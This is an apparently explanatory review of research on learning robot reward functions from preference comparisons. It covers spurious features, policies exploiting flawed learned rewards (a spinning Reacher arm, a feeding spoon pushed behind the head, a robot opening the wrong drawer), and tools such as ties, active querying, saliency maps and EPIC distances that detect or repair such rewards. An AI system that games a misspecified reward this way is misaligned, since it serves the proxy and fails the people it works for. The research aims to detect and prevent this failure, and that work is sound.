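The feeding robot moved the spoon into the person's head and even behind it, because of the signed difference mentioned earlier. Let $d$ be the position of the spoon along the line of approach, with zero at the mouth, negative values in front of it and positive values behind. If only this direction matters, the distance part of the true reward is $-|d|$. The network had learned something close to $d$ itself:

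| Position of the spoon | True reward for distance, $-\lvert d\rvert$ | Learned version, $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | 10 |

The two formulas are identical in front of the face, where all successful trajectories took place. This may help explain the robot's 60 per cent success rate, since a spoon heading for the back of the head may well deliver some food as it passes the mouth.

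In Itch Scratching, the robot tried to keep the tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles. Here too, the learned reward had correctly ranked flailing below scratching on the test data, but optimising it produced a different kind of flailing. This happened because the learned reward increased as the commands to the last two of the arm's seven joints became more positive, whereas the true reward penalises large commands in either direction. The learned reward's slopes also stayed roughly constant throughout a trajectory, although the value of a movement in this task depends on the circumstances. Pressing harder, for instance, is useful only up to the force limit.

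Only the spinning arm is clearly a distractor that became a spurious feature. The position of the spoon relative to the mouth is a causal input in Feeding, but the network used it in the wrong form. The joint commands in Itch Scratching also affect the true reward, through the penalty on their size. Deleting every input that has no effect on the true reward would therefore not fix the main error in Feeding.

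### Half Cheetah

Tien and colleagues also tested Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward mainly for moving forwards quickly. The learned reward was wrong when they used 780 comparisons, but roughly right when they used more:

| Comparisons | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Learned reward: policy trained on it | Learned reward: policy trained on the true reward | True reward: policy trained on the learned reward |
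|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 97.1% | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 |
| 7,140 | 99.3% | 684 | 676 | 2,968 |
| 52,326 | 99.7% | 191 | 816 | 1,237 |

The policy trained on the true reward earned 3,447 by that measure. The largest data set has the worst result in the last column, but there the optimiser failed to find behaviour that the learned reward would have favoured. That reward scored the good policy more than four times as high as the policy trained on it. Tien and colleagues think that more careful tuning and longer training would probably have produced a good policy.

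They attribute the exception to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward velocity, one of the network's direct inputs. This is plausible, but one task isn't enough to establish it. The shape of the reward may matter as well as the number of inputs. In Half Cheetah, a constant slope on velocity is nearly correct, whereas the rewards in the three failed tasks contain distances, for which the slope has to change sign at the target.

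Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, fits this pattern. Its true reward also contains distances and depends on nearly all the inputs. The reward learned from 52,326 comparisons correctly ranked 94.3 per cent of test pairs, yet the policy trained on it received a true reward of −747, compared with 179 for the policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward again scored the worse policy higher.

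### People, real robots and larger models

The preferences between trajectories came from formulas rather than human judges, and even the patient's comfort was part of the simulator's reward function. Error-free labels help the learner. When Tien and colleagues added simulated human errors, the resulting policies were generally worse. Correct answers from a person would leave the same ambiguity.

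The way the researchers generated their data may have made the problem harder in one respect. All the good trajectories came from an expert trained by reinforcement learning, and the worse ones came from the same expert with random actions mixed in. Any habit of the expert, such as usually turning a joint in one direction, could therefore correlate with high reward. Attempts by several people might vary more than one expert's. They also tried trajectories from different stages of an expert's training, and found no significant difference.

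The networks were small and the robots simulated, so the numbers don't transfer directly to current systems. But *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in two newer baselines. The baselines' accuracy on a cube-picking task fell from about 95 per cent to about 61 per cent when the researchers swapped the colours that had marked the correct cube.

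Much larger reward models can also mislead robots, including physical ones. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that score a robot's camera images against a written instruction. In simulation, they told a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and fine-tuned its policy, a network with 252 million parameters, on scores from a reward model called Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-drawer failures.

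Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each condition. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials before fine-tuning, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer, and 10.0 per cent after training on task completion.

They explain the rise with a standard result about optimisation that penalises departures from the starting policy. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability of a trajectory before training, the best policy under such a penalty gives it the probability

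$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average of the attempts it can replace. On the drawer task these were all attempts, which Robometer scored at 0.32 on average. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, so training made both more frequent. Robometer distinguished successes from failures well overall, because most failures achieved little and were easy to recognise.

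This differs from the collapse in Reacher, since the robot got better at the task while making a particular mistake more often. The error also had a different source. Robometer identified the task as opening a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

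## What makes the failure worse, and does more data cure it?

Tien and colleagues reran their experiments, changing one condition at a time. They removed irrelevant inputs, enlarged the reward network, added errors to the labels, hid inputs that mattered, and supplied a ready-made feature. They also tried to fix the failure with more comparisons, comparisons of the robot's own attempts, and a penalty for straying from the training data. Throughout, accuracy on held-out pairs predicted the quality of the resulting policy poorly, and some changes raised accuracy while making the policy worse.

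### Irrelevant inputs and larger networks

Eight of the 13 inputs in Reacher are distractors. Tien and colleagues removed them step by step, training on 7,140 comparisons, and the policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed. A network that does not receive the joints' speeds cannot reward spinning directly. Without the distractors, the network also used the causal inputs better. It mostly penalised the torque at one joint, as the true reward does, whereas with the distractors the learned reward had risen with that torque. Held-out accuracy rose only slightly.

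To measure how far a policy's behavior departs from the training data, the researchers estimated the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the states and actions in the comparisons and those the trained policy produced. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Removing the distractors reduced the divergence from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching. In Feeding, the divergence rose from 4.7 to 7.0, and the policy did not benefit, because the main error there involved a causal input, the signed distance between spoon and mouth.

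Even where deletion works, someone has to know which inputs are irrelevant, and joint learning was supposed to spare people that work.

Enlarging the network had mixed effects. Tien and colleagues compared the standard network from the main experiment with networks of up to four layers of 256 units. Performance improved steadily with size only in Feeding with the full 52,326 comparisons. In Reacher, with the same number of comparisons, performance first rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to do worse. Their measurements also showed that a larger network can match the true reward more closely on the training trajectories and still be further from it in the states that the optimised policy visits.

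### Wrong answers and missing ones

Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge. One chose between trajectories with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. Another gave less weight to the earlier part of a trajectory, a third skipped any pair in which both trajectories were poor, and the last gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time.

The Bradley-Terry judge mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of the pairs. Its errors cluster in close comparisons, because such a judge picks the worse trajectory 27 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 1, but only 0.7 per cent of the time when they differ by 5. Close comparisons are often the ones that could distinguish a causal feature from the features that usually occur with it, since pairs with very different rewards are easy to rank without the causal feature.

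Policies trained on the resulting rewards did much worse, yet test accuracy stayed high. For the Bradley-Terry judge and the judge who skipped pairs, it was at least as high as with perfect labels. Skipping pairs introduces no false labels and only removes comparisons between two bad attempts, but a reward learned without those comparisons may be wrong about which failures are worse.

Collecting more answers from the same noisy judge did not reduce the harm. Performance appeared to fall when the number of comparisons rose from 7,140 to 52,326, although the share of wrong labels barely changed. Noise also did more harm when distractors were present. In Feeding, the Bradley-Terry judge raised the KL divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

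### Causes that the learner cannot see

In another version of Feeding, Tien and colleagues withheld the inputs that describe what happens to the food, although the simulated judge's preferences still depended on it.

| | Success | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward with all causal inputs | 97.3% | 126.1 |
| Learned reward without the food inputs | 4.0% | −120.8 |
| True reward, with a policy that cannot see the food | 99.0% | 128.9 |

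The last row shows that a robot can feed someone without seeing the food. The simulator still computes the true reward from the food's actual position, so the robot can learn by trial and error that holding the spoon level increases the reward. A learned reward doesn't have access to that position and has to predict the judge's choices from the remaining inputs. In this case it put too much weight on the distance to the mouth, a joint angle and two of the motor commands. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

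The 97.3 per cent in the first row is well above the 60.3 per cent in the main experiment, which also supplied all the causal inputs. Tien and colleagues do not comment on the difference, but the most likely cause is the size of the network. The main experiment used the standard network. The 97.3 per cent run has a reported KL divergence of 4.732, and the same figure appears in the capacity test, apparently for a network with three layers of 256 units. Feeding was also the task in which larger networks helped.

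If that is right, the failure in Feeding was partly an engineering problem. But the robot's success doesn't show that its reward was correct. Tien and colleagues note that the successful reward overweighted one component of the distance to the mouth, much as the failed one did.

### A relation among many variables

In Itch Scratching, the robot still failed with more comparisons, a larger network, no distractors, perfect labels and all the relevant inputs. The network received all the numbers that determine whether a scratch counts but did not learn to combine them.

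Tien and colleagues then added a single input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred. Performance improved greatly, and the KL divergence fell from 15.6 to 8.6. The network's other inputs already contained this information, so the improvement suggests that learning the feature from comparisons was much harder than learning how to weight it.

### More comparisons of the same kind

A natural response is to collect more data. Tien and colleagues trained on three sets of comparisons, formed from every pair among 40, 120 and 324 trajectories:

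| | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: test accuracy | 93.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Reacher: success | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| Feeding: test accuracy | 89.1% | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Feeding: success | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% |
| Itch Scratching: test accuracy | 86.9% | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Itch Scratching: success | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

More data clearly helped in Feeding, but the gains were small in the other two tasks. In Reacher, the policy hit the target slightly more often with the largest set than with the smallest, but its average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

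The largest set contains 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but only about eight times as many trajectories, all from the same noisy expert. Extra comparisons of this kind help rank ordinary reaching movements more precisely, but they contain little information about an arm that spins much faster than any arm in the data.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues found that collecting data where the learned reward goes wrong did not cure the failure. They trained a reward and a policy, recorded 10 trajectories from that policy and labelled them correctly. They compared the new trajectories with one another and with all the old ones, then trained the reward and the policy further. After 50 rounds, the reward was still misidentified and the policy was still poor, even though test error was very low.

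This result is surprising, since a comparison between a spinning arm and a reaching arm directly contradicts a reward for spinning. The researchers do not say why the method failed. There may have been too little new data. If the initial set had 324 trajectories, the first round added 3,285 comparisons to the existing 52,326. Alternatively, each correction may only have led the policy to a different error. The experiment shows that a fixed procedure of this kind can fail, but it is too limited to show that feedback on the robot's own behaviour is useless in general.

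The researchers also tried to keep the robot close to the training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish states and actions in the data from those of an optimised policy, and subtracted its estimate $D$ of the divergence from the reward:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda D(s,a).$$

Tien and colleagues tested values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10, and the policy got worse. The classifier stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so the optimiser could exploit it as well as the learned reward, by finding behaviour that the classifier wrongly accepted as familiar. They expect that other forms of the penalty could work. For instance, a penalty on departures from a known starting policy does not need such a classifier.

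### The glass of water

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark of six tasks in small grid worlds where researchers can control the spurious feature. In offline preference learning, the learner can ask a person to compare trajectories, but only trajectories from a fixed collection.

In three of the six tasks, an agent has to walk to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stands still. A successful agent walks to the goal and stops, so calm water accompanies success in the data. But the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere, so a reward for calm water encourages it to stop whether or not it has reached the goal. The other three tasks use a misleading position or colour. In one, the agent must pick up a key, which is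 usually yellow during training but can be any colour in the test.

Chen and colleagues limited low-return trajectories to 10 per cent of the collection, because people rarely let real systems fail often enough to record many failures. The limit makes the problem harder, because failures such as an agent standing still in the wrong place show the difference between calm water and reaching the goal.

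Their method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), builds a ranking of trajectories. The reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights $\theta$ in place of one fixed set. At each step the method picks the trajectory $\xi$ whose position in the current ranking $T$ should reduce the uncertainty about the weights the most:

$$I = H(\theta \mid T, \xi) - H(\theta \mid \psi_\xi, T, \xi).$$

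Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\psi_\xi$ is the position of $\xi$ in the ranking. The person then compares $\xi$ with a few trajectories already in the ranking until its place is clear. Repeated halving takes about five answers in a ranking of 30, and the network's predictions can shorten the search. The new position implies a label for $\xi$ against every other trajectory in the ranking, and all these labels go into the training data.

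Chen and colleagues compared IMPEC with ordinary training on random pairs and with a standard active method that picks the single most informative pair. Each method received the same number of answers, 300 or 600 depending on the task. The table gives the average true return over five runs, with its standard deviation:

| Task | Random pairs | Most informative pair | IMPEC | p-value, IMPEC against random |
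|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid (water) | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 7.3 ± 10.0 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles (water) | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 5.3 ± 6.8 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava (water) | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 13.3 ± 8.4 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava (goal position) | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch (key colour) | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 9.9 ± 2.5 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to door (door position) | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

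The standard deviations with random pairs are large because some runs learned the right goal and others the spurious one. IMPEC mainly reduced how often a run went wrong. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed in two runs, while random pairs failed in six, as did choosing the most informative pairs without building a ranking. The evidence is suggestive, but only one of the six p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

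The ranking alone is not enough to cure the failure, because the rewards in the robot experiments failed even with a complete, error-free ranking. IMPEC also assumes that the answers are mostly correct. One mistake can put a trajectory in the wrong place in the ranking and produce a series of false labels, and Chen and colleagues tested only low levels of noise.

More data helped in this benchmark. With 900 random comparisons, some runs still failed, but with 1,500 the results varied as little as IMPEC's. The researchers describe 1,500 as ten times IMPEC's data, but that counts only the 150 pairs IMPEC began with. It is five times as much if all 300 of IMPEC's answers are counted.

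### Which data only repeat a correlation

More comparisons worked for the glass of water but hardly at all for the spinning arm. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why. It analyses what happens when comparisons are unlimited but always come from the same distribution. The paper is about language models, but training the simple models in its theory amounts to fitting a weighted sum of features with the Bradley-Terry loss.

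Take one causal feature $x$ and one spurious feature $z$, with $d_x$ and $d_z$ as in the laptop example. When score differences are small, the factor $1-\sigma(s)$ in the gradient is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{s}{4}$. Setting the average gradient to zero and solving for the spurious weight gives

$$w_z = \frac{2\left(E[d_x^2]\,E[d_z] - E[d_x d_z]\,E[d_x]\right)}{E[d_x^2]\,E[d_z^2] - E[d_x d_z]^2},$$

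where $E$ denotes an average over the training distribution. More comparisons make the estimates of these averages more precise, but the averages themselves do not change. Moya and colleagues conclude that $w_z$ is generically different from zero, and that part of the error in a new setting therefore remains however large the data set.

"Generically" allows for an important exception. The weight is zero if

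$$\frac{E[d_z]}{E[d_x]} = \frac{E[d_x d_z]}{E[d_x^2]},$$

that is, if preferred trajectories have just as much extra $z$ as their extra $x$ would lead one to expect. For small score differences, this holds when people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and care only about $x$. Unlimited data then remove the spurious weight, in line with the results of Skalse and colleagues on what comparisons can identify.

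More data from the same source therefore help when $x$ fully explains the choices and the data contain exceptions to the correlation. The rarer the exceptions, the more comparisons are needed. More data would probably help in the glass of water example, because some trajectories came from an almost random policy that could stop anywhere.

If $d_z = 3d_x$ in every pair, the formula's numerator and denominator are both zero, so even a million comparisons with the laptop on the left leave the weight undetermined. More data also do not help when $z$ accompanies a cause that the learner cannot see or a consistent bias of the judge. The remedy is to supply the missing input or collect data in which $z$ no longer accompanies it. The formula does not cover the spinning arm, which optimisation took to speeds outside the range of the data.

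Moya and colleagues also tested a neural network on artificial data. When they reversed the correlation, the network ranked only about 25 per cent of pairs correctly, and adding training data from the original distribution did not raise this figure.

### Choosing comparisons that break it

Active learning usually selects examples for labelling when the model's predictions are uncertain. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, explain why this can fail when the model relies on a spurious feature. They study classifiers, such as one that separates land birds from water birds. If most training photographs of water birds show them on water, the classifier may learn to recognise the background. It then labels a water bird on land as a land bird with high confidence, so an algorithm that selects uncertain examples passes over that picture.

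The same thing can happen with the weights 1 and 3 from the laptop example. For the pair with the laptop moved to the right, the model gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, so the pair looks uninformative. The prediction is much less certain for two nearly identical paths around a laptop on the left, with $d_x = 0.01$ and $d_z = 0.03$, but the answer repeats the old correlation. A pair with $d_x = 3$ and $d_z = -1$ would be uncertain, since its score difference is exactly zero, and also useful, but it can be queried only if it is already in the collection.

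Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues propose choosing which data to label by its source, for example the country a photograph comes from. They average the model's uncertainty over each source and request labels for data from the sources with the highest averages. This improved classifiers' accuracy on the groups they handled worst. For a household robot, a source might be a particular kitchen, but they did not test reward learning.

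*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) creates the missing comparisons by changing the environment. In one task, similar to the laptop example, a robot carries coffee across a table and has to learn which objects it should not pass over. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights, draws several varied settings of the weights from it, and computes the best trajectory for the robot under each. It then selects the two trajectories whose comparison would be most informative, and an outer search rearranges the objects on the table to make the comparison even more informative.

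When the laptop is always on the left, weights of 10 and 0 can lead to similar paths to weights of 0 and 3.33. When it is on the right, the two sets of weights lead to opposite paths, so one answer rules out one of the two hypotheses.

In simulation, the correlation between learned and true rewards on the table task reached 0.98 with CRED. A method that kept a single arrangement and showed variations on its current best path stalled at around 0.6 after about eight questions. Tung and colleagues also ran a study in which 25 people answered six questions per task. To be able to check the result, they told participants which behaviour to prefer. The median correlation on the table task was 0.97 with CRED and 0.51 with the single arrangement. Random trajectories in randomly chosen arrangements reached 0.75, which was not statistically significantly different from CRED.

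CRED assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it addresses only half of the joint learning problem. This assumption also makes its uncertainty estimates more reliable, since a distribution over four or five weights can cover all the explanations that fit the answers. A neural network has far more weights, and an approximate distribution over them may miss the right explanation. This may be why choosing the most informative pair helped so little in the grid worlds.

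A third approach adds *ties*, pairs that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature. Moya and colleagues assign the winner of each tie at random. In the laptop example, a tie has $d_x = 0$, so it has no effect on the weight for clearance. Averaged over the two possible labels, the gradient of the loss with respect to the spurious weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{w_z d_z}{2}\right) d_z.$$

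Gradient descent therefore moves $w_z$ towards zero and stops there, while the ordinary comparisons raise $w_x$ to compensate. In the neural network test, replacing a quarter of the training pairs with ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25 to about 70 per cent, without lowering accuracy on the original distribution.

Some ties correct the model more than others. The formula gives zero for a pair that the model already scores equally, and a larger value as the model's mistaken preference grows. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the ties with the largest difference in score. The most useful pairs are those on which the model is confident but should be indifferent, so this is nearly the opposite of choosing pairs on which it is unsure. In one test, a small language model recommended hotels after training on data in which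 seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, correlated with quality. After the researchers reversed that correlation, the model chose correctly 92.1 per cent of the time with 500 selected ties and 74.6 per cent with 500 random ones.

Reliable ties are hard to find. In the hotel test, the researchers knew which details were irrelevant and could swap them at will. Commenters on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method, agreed that ties cannot correct errors in the judgement used to build them. Editing a causal attribute can also change a spurious one, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) counters this by adding ties to its edited pairs. With a robot, physical constraints make ties even harder to find. For example, two paths with equal clearance but different positions along the table may not exist until someone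 moves the laptop.

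## How can a brittle reward be recognised before a robot acts on it?

A brittle reward can still be highly accurate on held-out comparisons, because they contain the same correlations as the training data. A larger test set from the same source makes the accuracy estimate more precise but does not remove those correlations.

When Tien and colleagues simulated labelling errors, rewards with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards that were trained on less data and had 98.5 per cent accuracy.

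Newer measures of agreement have the same weakness if the test pairs stay the same. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward's ranking of trajectories with a person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ count the pairs on which the two agree and disagree, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count the pairs that only the reward or only the person considers tied. Without ties, this is twice the accuracy minus one. The failed Reacher reward, with 96.6 per cent accuracy, would score 0.93 out of a possible 1. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), on reward models for robots, reports rank correlations with human ratings of up to 0.55 on 1,000 randomly chosen test cases. A random sample of cases again preserves whatever correlations the collection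 has.

### Which inputs change the reward

A *saliency map* shows how strongly the reward responds to each input. The simplest kind is the gradient $\partial \hat r/\partial s_i$ for each input $s_i$. For the laptop reward, the gradient is 1 for clearance and 3 for the position along the table, so the map shows the problem immediately. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied such methods to rewards, for the first time as far as they knew. They argue that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour needed to reach it, so a reward may be easier to inspect than a policy.

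Their first test was CoinFlipGoal, a grid world shown as an 11-by-11-pixel image. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network on the true rewards for an expert's moves, which is easier than learning from comparisons. The network received the images before and after each move. The correct rule needs both, since the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent has covered it. But the gradient was large only for pixels in the second image.

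Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if not. This works on the expert's moves because the agent covers the block when it reaches it. They tested the guess on inputs they made by hand. When they deleted the goal block, the network output nearly 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal block and put the agent on the first, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goal blocks, it was negative.

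The shortcut did little harm in a new environment with two permanent goals. A policy trained there on the learned reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The learned reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was the best option. The researchers point out that the same reward would fail badly if the environment contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because the agent would head for that object.

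They also studied two Atari games. Individual pixels mean little in these larger images, so they blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the reward changed, which gives an *occlusion map*. The Breakout reward depended mostly on the ball, but the Seaquest reward depended mostly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. Breakout updates its display one step too late for this to help. Hiding the score left the Breakout reward unchanged and made the Seaquest reward noisy. A policy trained on this noisy reward still earned 540 points in Seaquest without the score, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. The corresponding figures for Breakout were 90 and 259, so the reward that had passed the inspection produced the worse policy relative to the true reward.

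Saliency maps produce false alarms, and a clean map does not guarantee a good policy. A gradient measures every change in the reward's output, but many of these changes have no effect on behaviour. Doubling the reward doubles every gradient, and potential-based shaping can add a gradient for an irrelevant input, but neither changes the best policy. Conversely, a small change in the reward that swaps the best and second-best states can alter the policy completely.

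A gradient also describes only small changes. To estimate an input's total effect, one has to multiply the gradient by the input's range:

$$\Delta \hat r \approx \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial s_i}\,\Delta s_i.$$

Tien and colleagues plotted the learned reward's gradient with respect to each input at every time step of a trajectory, alongside that input's range. In Reacher, the joint speeds had small positive gradients but very large ranges, which together explain why the arm spun. Plotting each step separately also shows when a gradient fails to change sign as it should. In Feeding, for example, the gradient for the spoon's position stayed nearly constant.

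These maps explained the failures only afterwards, because the trajectories came from policies already trained on the faulty rewards. In the training data, the speeds would have stayed within ordinary ranges. An engineer could get an earlier warning by multiplying each gradient by the largest value the hardware allows for that input, such as a joint's top speed. This works only if the inputs have a clear meaning. For language reward models, some researchers instead use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for interpretable features inside the network.

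### Reversing a suspected correlation

Once someone suspects a particular correlation, a shifted test can check whether the reward relies on it. It needs only a person to say which trajectory in each new pair is better. Removing the correlation and reversing it test different things, as the laptop example shows for a pair whose better trajectory has one more unit of clearance:

| Learned weights on clearance and position | Score difference, laptop on the left ($d_z=3$) | Equal positions ($d_z=0$) | Laptop on the right ($d_z=-3$) |
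|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 1 | −8 |
| 0 and 3.33 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

When the positions are equal, a reward with weights of 1 on clearance and 3 on position still gives the right answer, because clearance has some weight. Only the reversed pair shows that position outweighs clearance. A reward that gives clearance no weight fails both tests.

A partial failure also gives evidence of which features a reward uses. A reward based only on colour would get every pair wrong after a colour swap. The baselines that Hwang and colleagues tested got 61 per cent right, which suggests a mixture of colour and size, either because each network used both or because some training runs learned colour and others learned size.

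Accuracy on shifted data may also predict behaviour better than ordinary accuracy. In Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, Hwang and colleagues trained rewards on three tasks and tested them on a fourth. They report a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy on shifted data and the success of the resulting policies, and say this accuracy reliably detects whether a reward has isolated the causes. Their evidence for this is limited, because the comparison covers only four training methods, whose accuracies on the fourth task ranged from 55 to 66 per cent, and the shift was a new task, not a reversed correlation.

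The main limitation is that somebody has to think of the correlation first. Nobody testing Reacher would have had an obvious reason to include a very fast arm. Saliency maps can help, and Michaud and colleagues recommend using them to generate hypotheses, then testing those with hand-made inputs. When the state is a list of numbers, one can easily take a recorded state, raise only the joint speed and see whether the learned reward rises. Since speed is irrelevant to the true reward, a steady rise is suspicious, though shaping could in principle also cause one. Changing a single number can also produce a physically impossible state, whose reward may not matter.

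### Distance from the true reward

In simulation, an experimenter can compare the learned reward directly with the true one, but subtracting one from the other would also count harmless differences such as shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that is unaffected by these differences, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

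The first step removes shaping. For a move from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, EPIC replaces the reward with

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states from the same distribution, and $A$ is a random action. If a designer adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, the first term in the brackets contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the second contributes $+\Phi(s)$, which cancel the addition. The remaining terms involve only averages of $\Phi$ over random states, and these cancel each other.

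The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance. Rewards that differ only by scale and shaping have a distance of 0, unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

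The correlation must be averaged over some set of moves, which Gleave and colleagues call the *coverage distribution*. They proved that a small distance limits how much true reward the robot loses by optimising the learned reward. The limit is proportional to a constant $K$, which must be at least as large as the ratio between how often the optimal policies make any given move and how often that move occurs in the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy spins an arm at speeds that the coverage distribution lacks, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee does not apply.

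They demonstrated the problem with a deliberately deceptive reward called Mirage. It equals the true reward in the small maze that Fu and colleagues had used, except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal:

| Reward | Distance from the true reward, random moves | Expert's moves | Mixture of both | True reward earned by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
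| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward earned −5.2. When EPIC compares rewards on random moves alone or expert moves alone, Mirage appears better than the reward that worked. A mixture of the two reveals Mirage's flaw because the expert moves get around the wall and the random moves then stray from the direct route. For the rewards learned from data, EPIC gave the same ranking under all three distributions of moves.

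Tien and colleagues measured the same effect in robot tasks. They computed EPIC distances from the true reward twice, once on the states in the training data and once on the states that arose during reinforcement learning:

| Learned reward | Distance on training states | Distance on states reached by optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
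| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network is closer to the true reward on the training states but further from it on the states that matter. When the distances are converted back to correlations, its correlation with the true reward drops from 0.91 to almost exactly zero. The noisy labels show a slight reversal of the same kind. All four distances in the last two rows correspond to correlations between 0.95 and 0.97, even though labelling errors considerably damaged the feeding policy. A small difference in distance can therefore accompany a large difference in behaviour.

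EPIC did detect the missing food inputs on training states alone. The reward without those inputs had a distance of 0.684, compared with 0.165 for a reward with all the inputs. A reward that cannot take the food into account is also wrong on ordinary trajectories, so the error shows up without any optimisation.

Later work has tried to improve the distance. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for evaluating learned rewards far outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Pairing random states $S$ and $S'$ creates moves that no robot could make, so the paper's own distance uses a model of the environment to favour realistic moves. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, which roughly means that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

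*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) deals with missing data. An agent on a 10 by 10 grid that can only step to neighbouring squares has fewer than 400 possible moves, but EPIC averages over at least 10,000 combinations. In an example with eight states, the researchers applied EPIC's first step to rewards that differed only by shaping, which should all have given the same value. The values matched with complete data, but had a standard deviation of 7.36 when about 77 per cent of the moves were missing. The researchers' own distance adds further averages over moves that did occur, and it varied less.

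All these distances require a second reward for comparison, as do the three measures in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). The weakest of the three is whether the estimated reward leads to a good action, and the strongest is whether it matches the true reward's values throughout. For use outside simulation, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agree. That may expose an unlucky training run, but not a correlation that all the methods learned from the same data, as both optimisers did in the laptop example.

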